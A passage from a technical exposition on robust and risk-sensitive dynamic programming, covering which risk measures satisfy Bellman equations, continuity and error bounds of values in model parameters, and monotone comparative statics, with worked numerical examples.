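Benyamine and colleagues consider only law-invariant risk measures, such as averages, percentiles and worst cases, whose scores depend only on the probability distribution of the return. They also exclude the trivial rule that gives everything the same score. They show that if $\rho$ satisfies either of the two Bellman equations, for fixed or redrawn kernels, then it leaves sure amounts unchanged, multiplying a return by a positive factor multiplies its score by the same factor, and the score of a sum of independent returns is the sum of their scores.

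A two-state example shows why the last two properties are needed. Suppose the process moves from the start to one of two states, each with known probability 1/2, and the returns from there are $X$ and $Y$, which are random because the kernel is. Ignoring discounting, the return at the start is $(X+Y)/2$ and its score is $\rho((X+Y)/2)$. The Bellman equation replaces $X$ and $Y$ with their scores before averaging, which gives $(\rho(X)+\rho(Y))/2$. If $Y$ is zero, the two agree only if halving a return halves its score. Given that, they agree in general only if $\rho(X+Y) = \rho(X) + \rho(Y)$.

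Most popular rules fail one of these tests:

- The entropic risk measure, $-\theta \ln \mathbb{E}[e^{-X/\theta}]$, fails the halving test. With $\theta = 4$, a return spread evenly between 0 and 16 scores 5.62. Half of that is 2.81, but a return spread evenly between 0 and 8 scores 3.35.
- Conditional value at risk, the average over a given fraction of worst outcomes, fails the adding test. If the fraction is one half, a return spread evenly between 0 and 1 scores 0.25. The sum of two independent returns of this kind scores 0.67, not 0.5, because a bad draw of one often comes with a good draw of the other.
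- The tenth percentile fails the adding test for the same reason. It gives each return 0.1 and their sum 0.45.

Benyamine and colleagues need one more assumption to finish the classification, and they consider two alternatives. The first is monotonicity, which certainty equivalents have by definition. A 2024 theorem by Mu, Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz implies that any monotone rule that adds up over independent returns is a weighted mixture of entropic risk measures with different degrees of caution, including the minimum, the average and the maximum as limiting cases. Rescaling the return is equivalent to changing the degree of caution, so the scaling property rules out weight on anything except these three cases.

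A third kind of process rules out the mixtures. It moves with random probability $Z$ to a state with a non-negative random return $X$, and otherwise to a state worth nothing. The return from the start is $ZX$, so the Bellman equation requires $\rho(ZX) = \rho(Z)\rho(X)$. The midpoint rule, one such mixture, violates this identity. If $Z$ and $X$ both range from 0 to 1, the rule assigns 0.5 to each of them and to their product, but the equation gives 0.25. Benyamine and colleagues apply the identity to returns spread evenly over various intervals and find that all the weight must be on one of the three rules.

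| Score of the random return | Fixed kernel | Kernel redrawn each period |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case (robust) | Bellman equation holds | Bellman equation holds |
| Best case (optimistic) | Bellman equation holds | Bellman equation holds |
| Average (risk-neutral) | fails | Bellman equation holds |
| Any other monotone, law-invariant rule | fails | fails |

Each entry applies to the Bellman equation for a given policy and to the one for the best policy. Earlier work had shown that the equations hold for the three rules, so the new part of the theorem is that they hold for no others.

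The second assumption replaces monotonicity with a form of continuity, under which a small average change in the quantiles of the return changes the score only a little. The average is then the only rule that satisfies the assumptions for redrawn kernels, and no rule satisfies them for fixed ones. By the scaling and adding properties, the average of $n$ independent copies of a return has the same score as the return itself. As $n$ grows, that average converges to the expected value, so by continuity the score must equal the expected value too. The worst case violates continuity because a very bad kernel with a tiny probability can change it a lot.

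### Why nested rules are not a counterexample

As shown in the second section, almost any one-step rule can be used to build a recursive utility, including several rules that the theorem excludes. This is consistent with the theorem, which concerns law-invariant scores for the whole return. A nested risk measure applies its rule again at each stage, so its score for the whole return is generally not law-invariant.

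When conditional value at risk is applied recursively, the score depends on how information arrives as well as on the distribution of the total. Suppose a person receives two independent amounts, each uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and scores them by the average of the worst half of outcomes. If the person learns the amounts one after the other, the nested rule scores the second at 0.25, adds this to the first and scores the result at 0.5. If the person learns the total all at once, the same rule gives 0.67, although the total has the same distribution. The recursion computes 0.5 correctly, but 0.5 is not the conditional value at risk of the total.

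Benyamine and colleagues show that the requirement stays equivalent to the original one if it allows one rule for the whole return and a different one for each step, so this relaxation admits no additional objectives. A modeller who wants other objectives has to give up either law-invariance of the total return or the restriction to one value per state.

The entropic rule fails the halving test even without discounting, although the multiplier rule has the same formula and did split into one-step scores earlier. The multiplier rule applied the exponential to everything uncertain, including which branch the process took. Benyamine and colleagues instead take the ordinary average over the branches for each kernel, and apply the risk measure only to the uncertainty about the kernel. A known 1/2 chance of reaching a state therefore multiplies its return by 1/2 inside the exponential.

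A discounted multiplier recursion with the same penalty at every date is also a nested score, not the entropic risk measure of total discounted payoffs.

To optimize the conditional value at risk or a percentile of the return itself, one can try enlarging the state, as the extra number $m$ did for mean–variance preferences. Benyamine and colleagues point to similar constructions for conditional value at risk when the kernel is known and only the path is random. One can also search over policies directly, for example by gradient methods. This search may have to include policies with memory, because without the Bellman equation there is no guarantee that any memoryless policy is optimal.

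## When is the value continuous in the model's parameters?

Every Bellman equation so far contains parameters that nobody knows exactly, such as the ambiguity radius, the penalty $\theta$ or the discount factor. The calculation would be of little use if a tiny error in one of them could change the value a lot. Over finitely many periods, the value is continuous in these parameters as long as every ingredient of the recursion varies continuously with them. For many rules, one can also bound how much the value changes.

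The two-move gamble (8, 4, 0, 6) shows what to expect. Suppose that at each point the probability of an up move can be anything from $1/2 - r$ to $1/2 + r$, where $r$ is the ambiguity radius. Under maxmin, the worst probability after an up move is $1/2 - r$, which gives a value of $6 - 4r$. After a down move it is $1/2 + r$, which gives $3 - 6r$. At the start the up branch is the better one, so the worst probability is $1/2 - r$ again, and the value is

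$$V_0(r) = \left(\tfrac12 - r\right)(6 - 4r) + \left(\tfrac12 + r\right)(3 - 6r) = 4.5 - 8r - 2r^2.$$

At $r = 0.1$ this equals the 3.68 found earlier. The maxmin score of the whole vector for a bent coin, whose two moves share one unknown probability, is also continuous in $r$. It equals $4.5 - 2r + 10r^2$ up to $r = 0.1$ and stays at 4.4 after that. Near $r = 0$, the recursive value is therefore four times as sensitive to ambiguity as this score.

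### Berge's theorem

The value at each stage is a maximum over actions, and under maxmin it also contains a minimum over probabilities. A maximum can jump if the set of options jumps, so we first define continuity for a set that depends on a parameter. Let $\Phi(\lambda)$ be such a set, and let $\lambda_n$ be any sequence that converges to $\lambda$.

- $\Phi$ is upper hemicontinuous at $\lambda$ if, however one picks points $x_n$ from the sets $\Phi(\lambda_n)$, some subsequence of them converges to a point of $\Phi(\lambda)$. The set then cannot suddenly shrink at $\lambda$.
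- $\Phi$ is lower hemicontinuous at $\lambda$ if every point of $\Phi(\lambda)$ is the limit of some points $x_n$ from the sets $\Phi(\lambda_n)$. The set then cannot suddenly grow at $\lambda$.

A set that meets both conditions varies continuously, as the range from $1/2 - r$ to $1/2 + r$ does when $r$ changes. The set of allowed loans does not vary continuously when loans have a minimum size. If a borrower can take either nothing or any amount from 1 up to a credit limit $b$, borrowing 1 suddenly becomes possible when $b$ reaches 1, and the borrower's value can jump there.

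The mathematician Claude Berge proved the following theorem in the 1950s. If $f(x, \lambda)$ is continuous, and $\Phi(\lambda)$ is non-empty, closed, bounded and varies continuously, then

$$v(\lambda) = \max_{x \in \Phi(\lambda)} f(x, \lambda)$$

is continuous, and the set of maximisers is upper hemicontinuous. (Here $x$ ranges over a space of finite dimension. In general the sets must be compact.)

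To prove that $v$ is continuous at $\lambda$, let $\lambda_n \to \lambda$ and let $x_n$ be a maximiser at $\lambda_n$. By upper hemicontinuity, any subsequence of $(x_n)$ has a further subsequence that converges to some $x$ in $\Phi(\lambda)$. Along it, $v(\lambda_n) = f(x_n, \lambda_n)$ tends to $f(x, \lambda) \le v(\lambda)$, so $\limsup v(\lambda_n) \le v(\lambda)$. Now let $x^*$ be a maximiser at $\lambda$. By lower hemicontinuity, some points $y_n$ in $\Phi(\lambda_n)$ converge to $x^*$. Since $v(\lambda_n) \ge f(y_n, \lambda_n)$, which tends to $f(x^*, \lambda) = v(\lambda)$, we have $\liminf v(\lambda_n) \ge v(\lambda)$. Hence $v(\lambda_n) \to v(\lambda)$ and $f(x, \lambda) = v(\lambda)$, so limits of maximisers are themselves maximisers.

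### Continuity by backward induction

Write the Bellman equation with the parameter visible:

$$V_t(x, \lambda) = \max_{a \in A(x, \lambda)} W\big(x, a, M_{x,a}(V_{t+1}(\cdot, \lambda); \lambda); \lambda\big), \qquad V_T(x, \lambda) = g(x, \lambda).$$

Suppose the payoffs, the aggregator $W$ and the one-step certainty equivalents $M$ are jointly continuous in the state, the action, the future values and $\lambda$, and the sets $A(x, \lambda)$ satisfy the conditions in Berge's theorem. Then every $V_t$ is jointly continuous in the state and $\lambda$.

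The value at time $T$ is continuous because $g$ is. If the value at $t+1$ is continuous, a small change in $x$, $a$ or $\lambda$ changes the future values only slightly, and therefore also $M$ and $W$. The expression to be maximised is then continuous, and so is its maximum, by Berge's theorem. Repeating this step $T$ times proves that the value at the start is continuous. An infinite horizon again needs a separate argument.

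The assumption on $M$ is easy to check for the rules in the second section. For maxmin, it follows from applying Berge's theorem to the minimum over the prior set. The multiplier formula is continuous for every $\theta > 0$, and the smooth rule is continuous whenever $\phi$ and its inverse are.

Shapiro and Li give a proof of this kind for problems in which the ambiguity set can depend on past shocks, applying Berge's theorem twice at each stage, once for nature and once for the controller. They prove continuity in the state and in the past shocks, which covers parameters too, since one can treat a parameter as a state variable that never changes. They point out that the ambiguity sets automatically vary continuously with past shocks if they do not depend on those shocks or if the shocks can take only finitely many values. If a parameter changes the sets, as a radius does, one must still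 check that the sets vary continuously with it.

Hafsi, Mekkaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Gradient Learning for Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes under Wasserstein Ambiguity*, compare two ambiguity sets by their Hausdorff distance, the furthest that any member of either set lies from the nearest member of the other. For the range around 1/2, changing the radius from $r$ to $r'$ moves the set by $|r - r'|$. They assume that a small change in the state or action moves the set only a little. By Berge's theorem, the value of any fixed policy is then continuous in the state.

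### How far the value can move

Continuity alone doesn't reveal how large an error to expect. A bound comes from two properties that maxmin, variational and multiplier rules share, monotonicity and translation invariance. Suppose two lists of future values, $V$ and $V'$, differ by at most $d$ in every state. Then $V \le V' + d$, so

$$M(V) \le M(V' + d) = M(V') + d.$$

Swapping the two lists gives the opposite inequality. The certainty equivalent therefore changes by no more than the largest change in its inputs. The maximum over a fixed set of actions has the same property.

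Now compare two parameter values, $\lambda$ and $\lambda'$, with the additive aggregator and the same $\beta$. Let $D_t$ be the largest difference between the two value functions at date $t$. Let $\eta_t$ be the largest error from a single step, that is, the most that $r_t + \beta M(v)$ changes in any state and for any action when $\lambda'$ replaces $\lambda$ and $v$ stays at $V_{t+1}(\cdot, \lambda)$. Replacing $v$ by the other model's values adds at most $\beta D_{t+1}$. Hence $D_t \le \eta_t + \beta D_{t+1}$, and

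$$D_0 \le \eta_0 + \beta \eta_1 + \dots + \beta^{T-1}\eta_{T-1} + \beta^T D_T.$$

With $\beta = 0.96$ and 50 periods, a one-step error of 0.1 at every date adds up to at most 2.2, compared with at most 5 without discounting.

In the two-move gamble, replacing a radius of 0 by $r$ lowers a one-step score by $r$ times the gap between the two possible values. The gaps at radius 0 are 4 after an up move, 6 after a down move and 3 at the start. The bound on the total error is thus $6r + 3r = 9r$, and the true error is $8r + 2r^2$.

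| Radius $r$ | After up | After down | Start | Lowest value the bound allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 3 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 0.05 | 5.8 | 2.7 | 4.095 | 4.05 |
| 0.1 | 5.6 | 2.4 | 3.68 | 3.6 |
| 0.2 | 5.2 | 1.8 | 2.82 | 2.7 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The bound is slightly loose because it applies the larger of the two errors, $6r$, to both branches. At $r = 1/2$ the opponent can make the down move certain, so only the error on that branch counts and the bound is exact.

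A rule without translation invariance can magnify errors. The Kreps–Porteus rule that averages square roots and squares the result assigns the value 4 to an even chance of 0 or 16. Adding 0.01 to both outcomes raises the value to 4.205, a change about twenty times as large as the change in the inputs. The value is still continuous, but when an outcome is near zero, no fixed multiple of the input error bounds the output error.

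### The Epstein–Zin case

Epstein–Zin utility also lacks translation invariance, but multiplying every future value by a positive constant multiplies the certainty equivalent $M(V) = (\mathbb{E}V^\alpha)^{1/\alpha}$ by the same constant. Since $M$ is also increasing, $V \le e^d V'$ in every state implies $M(V) \le e^d M(V')$. The logarithm of $M$ therefore changes by no more than the largest change in the logarithms of the future values.

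Today's consumption dampens the error further. If $m$ is the certainty equivalent of the future, a one per cent rise in $m$ raises today's utility by about $s$ per cent, where

$$s = \frac{\beta m^\rho}{(1-\beta)c^\rho + \beta m^\rho}$$

is the future's share, a number between 0 and 1. Let $D_t$ and $\eta_t$ now measure differences between logarithms, and let $s_t$ be the largest share that can occur at date $t$. The same steps as before give $D_t \le \eta_t + s_t D_{t+1}$, so

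$$D_0 \le \eta_0 + s_0\eta_1 + s_0 s_1 \eta_2 + \dots$$

The share replaces $\beta$. It equals $\beta$ when $\rho = 0$, where the aggregator becomes $c^{1-\beta}m^\beta$, but can be larger otherwise.

The consumer from the second section has 20 today and either 5 or 20 tomorrow, with $\beta = 1/2$ and $\alpha = -1$. If the chance of the 5 is 0.6 instead of 0.5, the certainty equivalent of tomorrow falls from 8 to 7.14, or by 0.113 in logarithms. With $\rho = 1$, the value of the plan falls from 14 to 13.57, or by 0.031 in logarithms. With $\rho = -1$, it falls from 11.43 to 10.53, or by 0.082, because the date with lower consumption then counts for more and the future's share is above 0.7. Assuming that errors shrink by a factor of $\beta$ each period would therefore underestimate the error when $\rho = -1$.

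The parameters $\alpha$ and $\rho$ can pass through zero without a jump in the value, although the formula divides by them. As $\alpha$ tends to 0, the certainty equivalent tends to the geometric mean. In the example with even chances, the geometric mean is 10, which lies between the certainty equivalents of 8 for $\alpha = -1$ and 12.5 for $\alpha = 1$.

Utility must be bounded away from zero, however, since the bound uses logarithms. Suppose that $\alpha = -1$ and that tomorrow's value is 16, except for a one-in-a-thousand chance of a disaster. The certainty equivalent is 13.8 if the disaster leaves a value of 0.1, 6.2 if it leaves 0.01, and 0.94 if it leaves 0.001. If it leaves exactly 0, the certainty equivalent is 0 for every positive probability of disaster and 16 when the probability is 0. A modeller who is unsure of both the probability and the severity of a disaster therefore cannot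 rely on continuity here.

### Queues and dividends

The gamble's error was roughly proportional to the ambiguity radius, and two applied models in continuous time behave in the same way.

*Brownian control problems for a multiclass M/M/1 queueing problem with model uncertainty* (Cohen, 2018) studies a single server with several classes of customer, each with a finite queue. The manager divides the server's effort between the classes and can turn customers away. Waiting and rejections both cost money, and the manager doubts the estimated arrival and service rates. An imaginary opponent can change these rates but incurs a relative entropy penalty divided by an ambiguity parameter $\varepsilon$. At $\varepsilon = 0$ the manager trusts the estimates completely.

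When the server is almost fully busy, the total workload is enough to describe all the queues, and it moves like a random walk with very small steps. Cohen proves that for some constant $C$ the lowest achievable cost differs from its value at $\varepsilon = 0$ by at most $C\varepsilon$, whatever the initial workload. To prove this, Cohen runs the two models with the same random noise and shows that their workloads differ by at most a constant times $\varepsilon$ times the time elapsed.

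The proportionality follows from the Bellman equation. Let $V'$ be the cost of one more unit of workload, $\sigma$ the volatility of the workload and $i$ the discount rate. If the opponent pushes the workload up at rate $\sigma\psi$, it gains $\sigma\psi V'$ and incurs a penalty of $\psi^2/(2\varepsilon)$ per unit of time. The best push is $\psi = \varepsilon\sigma V'$, which gives a net gain of $\varepsilon\sigma^2(V')^2/2$. The manager can always remove a unit of work at the rejection cost $k$, so $V'$ never exceeds $k$. The extra cost, discounted over all time, is therefore at most $\varepsilon\sigma^2k^2/(2i)$.

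In *Optimal Dividends Under Model Uncertainty*, Chakraborty, Cohen and Young (2021) consider an insurer whose surplus grows at an uncertain average rate $m$ and fluctuates with volatility $\sigma$. The insurer pays dividends until the surplus runs out. With $\varepsilon$ again measuring ambiguity, the value differs from the value without ambiguity by at most a constant times $\varepsilon$. The best policy pays out all surplus above a threshold. A unit of surplus is always worth at least 1, because the insurer can pay it out at once. Ambiguity therefore lowers the net growth from keeping a surplus to at most $m - \varepsilon\sigma^2/2$. Once $\varepsilon$ reaches $2m/\sigma^2$, the insurer gains nothing by waiting and pays out the whole surplus immediately.

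### Best actions can jump

When Berge's theorem applies, the value is continuous in the parameters, but the optimal action can jump. In the two-move gamble, suppose that after a down move the decision maker can take a sure 2.2 instead of the gamble between 0 and 6. The gamble is worth $3 - 6r$, so they choose it when $r$ is below 2/15, about 0.133, and switch to the sure amount above that. The value after a down move is the larger of $3 - 6r$ and 2.2, which is continuous at the switch. The value at the start is $4.5 - 8r - 2r^2$ before the switch and $4.1 - 5.8r + 4r^2$ after it, and both formulas give about 3.40 at the switch.

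The slope changes there, from −8.5 to −4.7. A learning method that follows the slope of the value has to allow for these kinks. Hafsi and colleagues develop a method of this kind, which adjusts a policy's parameters step by step to improve its robust score. Nature's worst distribution can switch as abruptly as the controller's action. Hafsi and colleagues show that in general the score has only one-sided derivatives, each equal to the smallest or largest expected derivative over the distributions that are currently worst.

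If the best action is unique, it varies continuously, because any limit of best actions is itself a best action. The optimal dividend threshold is unique, and Chakraborty and colleagues prove that it is continuous in $\varepsilon$. The queue's manager turns work away at a cut-off, and Cohen proves continuity only at values of $\varepsilon$ where the cut-off is unique. A whole interval of cut-offs can be optimal if the yearly cost of holding a unit of work, divided by the discount rate, equals the cost of rejecting it. The manager is then indifferent between rejecting the work now and keeping it for ever. As $\varepsilon$ approaches such a value, the optimal cut-offs can approach any part of the interval, but their limits cannot lie outside it. The insurer could have an interval of best thresholds only if the holding reward grew exactly as fast as the discount rate, and Chakraborty and colleagues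 assume that it grows more slowly.

### When ambiguity makes the value smoother

A function is Lipschitz if it never changes by more than a fixed multiple of the change in its argument. Values with this property are easier to approximate on a grid or to learn from data. Well-behaved payoffs and transitions do not guarantee that the value is Lipschitz. *Lipschitz Regularity in Wasserstein Robust Stochastic Optimal Control* (Wang and Blanchet, 2026) gives a counterexample with no randomness or decisions.

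In one example, the state $x$ lies between 0 and 1 and doubles every period until it reaches 1, where it stays. The horizon is infinite and the discount factor is $1/\sqrt2$. The payoff is 0 when $x \le 1/2$ and $\sqrt{x} - 1/\sqrt2$ when $x > 1/2$. The value is then $\sqrt{x}$, since $\sqrt{2x}/\sqrt2 = \sqrt{x}$ in the lower half. Moving the state from 0 to 0.0001 raises the value from 0 to 0.01, a change 100 times as large. This ratio grows without limit closer to 0, because the gap between nearby states doubles each period while the weight on future payoffs falls by less than half.

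The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance one must move probability to turn one into the other. Suppose nature can pick any distribution for the next state within Wasserstein distance $\delta$ of the model's. Wang and Blanchet prove that for every positive $\delta$, the robust value is locally Lipschitz in the state, with a constant at most of order $1/\delta$, if payoffs and transitions are Lipschitz and do not grow too fast.

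The proof compares two nearby states. Their next-state distributions lie within some small distance $\gamma$ of each other, so every distribution within $\delta$ of the first lies within $\delta + \gamma$ of the second. The question is then how much more harm nature can do from a single state when its radius grows from $\delta$ to $\delta + \gamma$. Take any distribution $\nu$ in the larger ball and mix it with the model's own distribution, with weight $\delta/(\delta + \gamma)$ on $\nu$. The mixture lies in the smaller ball. Because payoffs are non-negative, its expected value exceeds that of $\nu$ by at most $H\gamma/(\delta + \gamma)$, where $H$ is the expected value under the model. The extra harm is therefore at most $H\gamma/\delta$, which is proportional to the distance between the two states. (Wang and Blanchet use a duality argument that also covers other versions of the Wasserstein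 distance.)

In the doubling example this bounds the slope by about $0.7 + 2/\delta$, or 21 for a radius of 0.1. The steep part near 0 disappears, since nature can send any state up to $\delta/2$ to 0, where the value is 0. The effect of a small radius is therefore not proportional to the radius. At $x = \delta/2$ the value drops from $\sqrt{\delta/2}$ to 0, a drop of five times the radius when $\delta = 0.02$ and fifty times when $\delta = 0.0002$. In the queue, the rejection cost limits the slope of the value even without ambiguity, so the effect stays proportional.

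Relative entropy does not smooth the value in this way. When the next state is certain under the model, any other distribution has infinite relative entropy, so nature has no alternatives and the value is still $\sqrt{x}$.

Wang and Blanchet obtain the same regularity when nature can change only the distribution of a random shock, provided that shifting the state has the same effect as shifting the shock by a proportional amount. For example, if tomorrow's cash is today's cash plus a deposit plus a random amount, having one more unit today has the same effect as increasing the random amount by one unit.

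### Models estimated from data

The centre of an ambiguity set is often estimated from a sample, so the value should converge as the sample grows. *Data-driven robust Markov decision processes on Borel spaces* (Ramani, 2026) studies infinite-horizon discounted problems in which the distribution of the shocks is unknown. The ambiguity set contains every distribution within a chosen distance of the observed frequencies. If this distance shrinks at a suitable rate as observations accumulate, the robust value and the cost the robust policy actually incurs both converge to the true optimal value with probability one.

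The proof requires that when distributions get close in the chosen distance, their averages of any bounded continuous function also get close. Relative entropy, total variation and Wasserstein distance all meet this condition. For a finite sample, the robust value is also, with high probability, an upper bound on the robust policy's true cost. Ramani shows by a counterexample that treating the observed frequencies as the true distribution cannot provide this guarantee at every confidence level, however large the sample.

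### Where continuity fails

Shapiro and Li warn that ambiguity sets which are only upper semicontinuous (their term for upper hemicontinuous) are not enough. For example, suppose a decision maker chooses any amount $a$ from 0 to 1 and receives $a$, plus 1 if an up move follows. For $a$ below 1 the probability of an up move is known to be 1/2, but at $a = 1$ it can be anything from 0.4 to 0.6. The set grows suddenly at $a = 1$, which upper hemicontinuity allows. Choosing 0.99 is worth 1.49 and choosing 0.999 is worth 1.499, but choosing 1 is worth only 1.4 in the worst case. There is no best action, so the maximum in the Bellman equation doesn't exist.

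The value can also jump when the set of distributions shrinks suddenly. Suppose nature may pick any distribution that gives probability only to outcomes possible under a reference model, and the model assigns probability $q$ to losing everything. Nature can make the loss certain for every positive $q$ but not at $q = 0$, where the value jumps from 0 to the full payoff. Relative entropy balls of a fixed, finite radius avoid this jump, because the largest probability they allow for the loss falls to 0 as $q$ does.

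The set of priors can jump without causing a jump in the value. Adding mixtures of priors to the set never changes a maxmin score, so if a model switched from just the two probabilities 0.4 and 0.6 to the whole range between them, every score would stay the same. For worst-case risk measures, Moresco, Righi and Pesenti (2026), in *Dual Representation of Robust Risk Measures and Uncertainty Sets*, handle this by using the largest uncertainty set that gives the same scores, and they link the continuity of the measure to the continuity of that set. For maxmin over finitely many states, the largest such set is the closed convex hull of the prior set, and the score of every payoff vector is continuous in a parameter exactly when this hull varies continuously.

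Bayesian updating causes a further difficulty when a model specifies probabilities for terminal states and the one-step probabilities have to come from division by $P(A)$. Suppose a message has probability $q$ and a bet then wins or loses with equal chances. The decision maker allows the probabilities of "message and win" and "message and lose" to be wrong by up to $r$ each. Given the message, the lowest probability of winning is

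$$\frac{q/2 - r}{q} = \frac12 - \frac{r}{q},$$

or 0 if $r$ is more than $q/2$. With $r = 0.01$, it is 0.48 for a message of probability 0.5, 0.4 for one of probability 0.1, and 0 for one of probability 0.02. If $r$ and $q$ both shrink to zero, the limit can be anything from 0 to 1/2, depending on their ratio. No choice of continuation value at $q = 0$ can make it continuous.

For a prize of 1, the maxmin score at the start hardly changes, because the message has a probability of at most $q + 2r$. A tiny revision in the model can still switch the decision maker's choice after the message from taking the bet to refusing it. The value at the start also jumps when the one-step rule there does not depend on how unlikely a branch is, as with the plain minimum. Specifying the one-step probabilities directly at every point avoids the problem because it requires no division. So does requiring every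 prior to give each message at least some fixed positive probability.

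## When does the value only rise, or only fall, as a parameter grows?

A modeller often cares most about whether the value rises or falls as a parameter changes, for example whether trusting a model less can ever raise a plan's value. Continuity limits how far the value can move when the parameter changes slightly, but doesn't determine the direction. For a recursive value, it is enough to check the direction at each step of the recursion.

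### Checking one step is enough

In the Bellman equation of the previous section, raising the parameter from $\lambda$ to $\lambda'$ never lowers the value at any point in the tree if two conditions hold. First, the increase never lowers a terminal payoff, never removes an action, and never lowers the result of $M$ or $W$ when their other inputs stay the same. Second, as usual, $M$ and $W$ never fall when future values rise.

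The proof works backwards. The claim holds at the endpoints by assumption. If it holds at date $t+1$, then for every action $a$

$$M_{x,a}\big(V_{t+1}(\cdot,\lambda);\lambda\big) \;\le\; M_{x,a}\big(V_{t+1}(\cdot,\lambda');\lambda\big) \;\le\; M_{x,a}\big(V_{t+1}(\cdot,\lambda');\lambda'\big).$$

The first inequality holds because future values are higher, and the second because the one-step rule has increased. The same two steps show that the inequality still holds after applying $W$, so each action is worth at least as much under $\lambda'$. The action that was best under $\lambda$ is still available, so the maximum cannot have fallen. *The Principle of Optimality in Dynamic Programming* (Light, 2026) proves the part about higher future values in this way for expected payoffs. The argument also covers a fixed strategy, where there is no maximum to take.

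As the parameter grows, the one-step rule has to move in the same direction for every list of future values that can occur. In the gamble (8, 4, 0, 6), suppose that $p$ is the known probability of an up move at both points. A higher $p$ raises the average payoff after an up move, because it shifts probability from 4 to 8, but lowers it after a down move, because it shifts probability from 6 to 0. The average payoff of the whole gamble falls from 4.5 at $p = 0.3$ to 4.4 at $p = 0.4$, then rises back to 4.5 at $p = 0.5$.

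### Payoffs and caution

Raising a payoff never lowers the value, because certainty equivalents are monotone by definition. Mean–variance scoring lacks this property when the stakes are large. If the score is the mean minus a twentieth of the variance, an even chance of 0 or 20 scores 5, but an even chance of 0 or 30 scores 3.75. The variational rule with the matching quadratic cost gives 5 in both cases.

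For the cautious rules, the direction usually follows from the formula:

- Under maxmin, a larger prior set gives nature more to choose from, so the minimum cannot rise. A larger ambiguity radius has the same effect if the sets are nested, meaning that each contains the smaller ones.
- Under a variational rule, a higher cost $c(p)$ raises every expression inside the minimum, so the value cannot fall. In the multiplier rule the cost is $\theta$ times a number that is never negative, so the value rises with $\theta$.
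- Under the smooth rule, the value falls when $\phi$ becomes more concave, meaning that a new function $\tilde\phi = h \circ \phi$ replaces it, where $h$ is increasing and concave.

The last claim follows from Jensen's inequality, by which averaging before applying a concave function gives at least as much as averaging afterwards. If $X$ is the list of the models' expected values, then

$$\tilde\phi^{-1}\big(\mathbb{E}\,h(\phi(X))\big) \;\le\; \tilde\phi^{-1}\big(h(\mathbb{E}\,\phi(X))\big) = \phi^{-1}\big(\mathbb{E}\,\phi(X)\big).$$

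Flynn, Schmidt and Toda (2022), in *Robust Comparative Statics for the Elasticity of Intertemporal Substitution*, prove this result and the one for larger prior sets in a general model of saving and investment. The table gives the score of (8, 4, 0, 6) at the start, with caution increasing from left to right.

| Rule | Least cautious | Middle | Most cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maxmin, radius 0, 0.1, 0.2 | 4.5 | 3.68 | 2.82 |
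| Variational, cost $k(p-1/2)^2$ with $k$ = 40, 20, 10 | 4.28 | 4.04 | 3.54 |
| Multiplier, $\theta$ = 8, 4, 2 | 3.93 | 3.36 | 2.40 |
| Smooth, $\phi$ = $\sqrt{x}$, $\ln x$, $-1/x$ | 4.48 | 4.45 | 4.41 |

Moving a prior set without enlarging it can raise some values and lower others. If the range of up probabilities shifts from 0.4–0.6 to 0.5–0.7, the value after an up move rises from 5.6 to 6, the value after a down move falls from 2.4 to 1.8, and the score at the start rises to 3.9.

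### Risk aversion, substitution and discounting

The Epstein–Zin certainty equivalent $(\mathbb{E}V^\alpha)^{1/\alpha}$ is a power mean, which by Jensen's inequality never falls when its exponent $\alpha$ rises. Relative risk aversion is $1-\alpha$, so more risk aversion lowers the value. This is why, in the earlier example, the even chance of 5 or 20 was worth less for $\alpha = -1$ than for $\alpha = 1$.

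The aggregator is also a power mean, of today's consumption and the certainty equivalent $m$, with weights $1-\beta$ and $\beta$ and exponent $\rho$. The value therefore rises with $\rho$, and so with the elasticity of intertemporal substitution. People with a higher elasticity mind uneven consumption over time less, so an uneven plan lowers their value less. In the example with consumption of 20 today, $m = 8$ and $\beta = 1/2$, the value is 11.4 for an elasticity of 1/2 and 12.6 for an elasticity of 1.

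This depends on the weights adding up to 1. The value is then the constant level of consumption that would be just as good as the plan, so it has the same meaning for every $\rho$. Some authors instead write the aggregator as $(c^\rho + \beta m^\rho)^{1/\rho}$. With $c = m = 10$ and $\beta = 1/2$, this gives 22.5 for $\rho = 1/2$ and 15 for $\rho = 1$, so the value falls as $\rho$ grows, even though consumption is the same at both dates.

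With the additive aggregator $r + \beta M(V)$ and non-negative payoffs, every continuation value is non-negative, so a higher discount factor $\beta$ cannot lower the value. If all payoffs are costs, a higher $\beta$ cannot raise it. If payoffs have mixed signs, the value can fall and then rise. For example, a loss of 3 tomorrow and a gain of 4 the day after give a value of $-3\beta + 4\beta^2$, which is 0 at $\beta = 0$, −0.5 at $\beta = 1/2$ and 1 at $\beta = 1$. In the Epstein–Zin form, a higher $\beta$ moves weight from today to the future, which lowers the value whenever the future is worse than today. With 20 today, $m = 8$ and $\rho = 1$, raising $\beta$ from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers the value from 14 to 9.2.

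### How quickly ambiguity adds to cost

Tzortzis, Charalambous and Charalambous (2014), in *Dynamic Programming Subject to Total Variation Distance Ambiguity*, consider a controller who minimises costs while nature picks any next-state distribution within a distance $R$ of the model's. Total variation distance here is the sum of the absolute differences between probabilities, so nature can move up to $R/2$ of probability from some outcomes to others. It does the most harm by taking probability from the cheapest outcome and giving it to the most expensive one. While the cheapest outcome has enough probability to take, the worst expected cost is

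$$\mathbb{E}_q[V] + \frac{R}{2}\big(\max V - \min V\big).$$

Suppose the costs are 0, 4 and 10, with probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, so the expected cost is 5. Nature first moves the 0.2 probability from cost 0 to cost 10, which adds 10 per unit of probability and raises the expected cost to 7. It then has to take probability from cost 4, which adds only 6 per unit. Once nature has moved 0.7 in total, the cost is 10 for certain and can rise no further.

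The worst-case cost is therefore non-decreasing and concave in the radius, so it never falls and rises more and more slowly. *Extremum Problems with Total Variation Distance and their Applications* (2013) proves this for single-step problems in general. Finding the worst distribution is a linear program, which maximises a linear function under linear constraints, and the radius enters only as the limit in one constraint. If $p_1$ is the worst distribution at radius $R_1$ and $p_2$ at $R_2$, their midpoint is allowed at the average radius and costs the average of the two worst costs, so the worst cost at the average radius is at least that high. Choosing the action with the lowest worst-case cost preserves concavity, because the minimum of several concave functions is concave. For a decision maker who maximises rewards, the same argument shows that the one-step value is non-increasing and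 convex in the radius.

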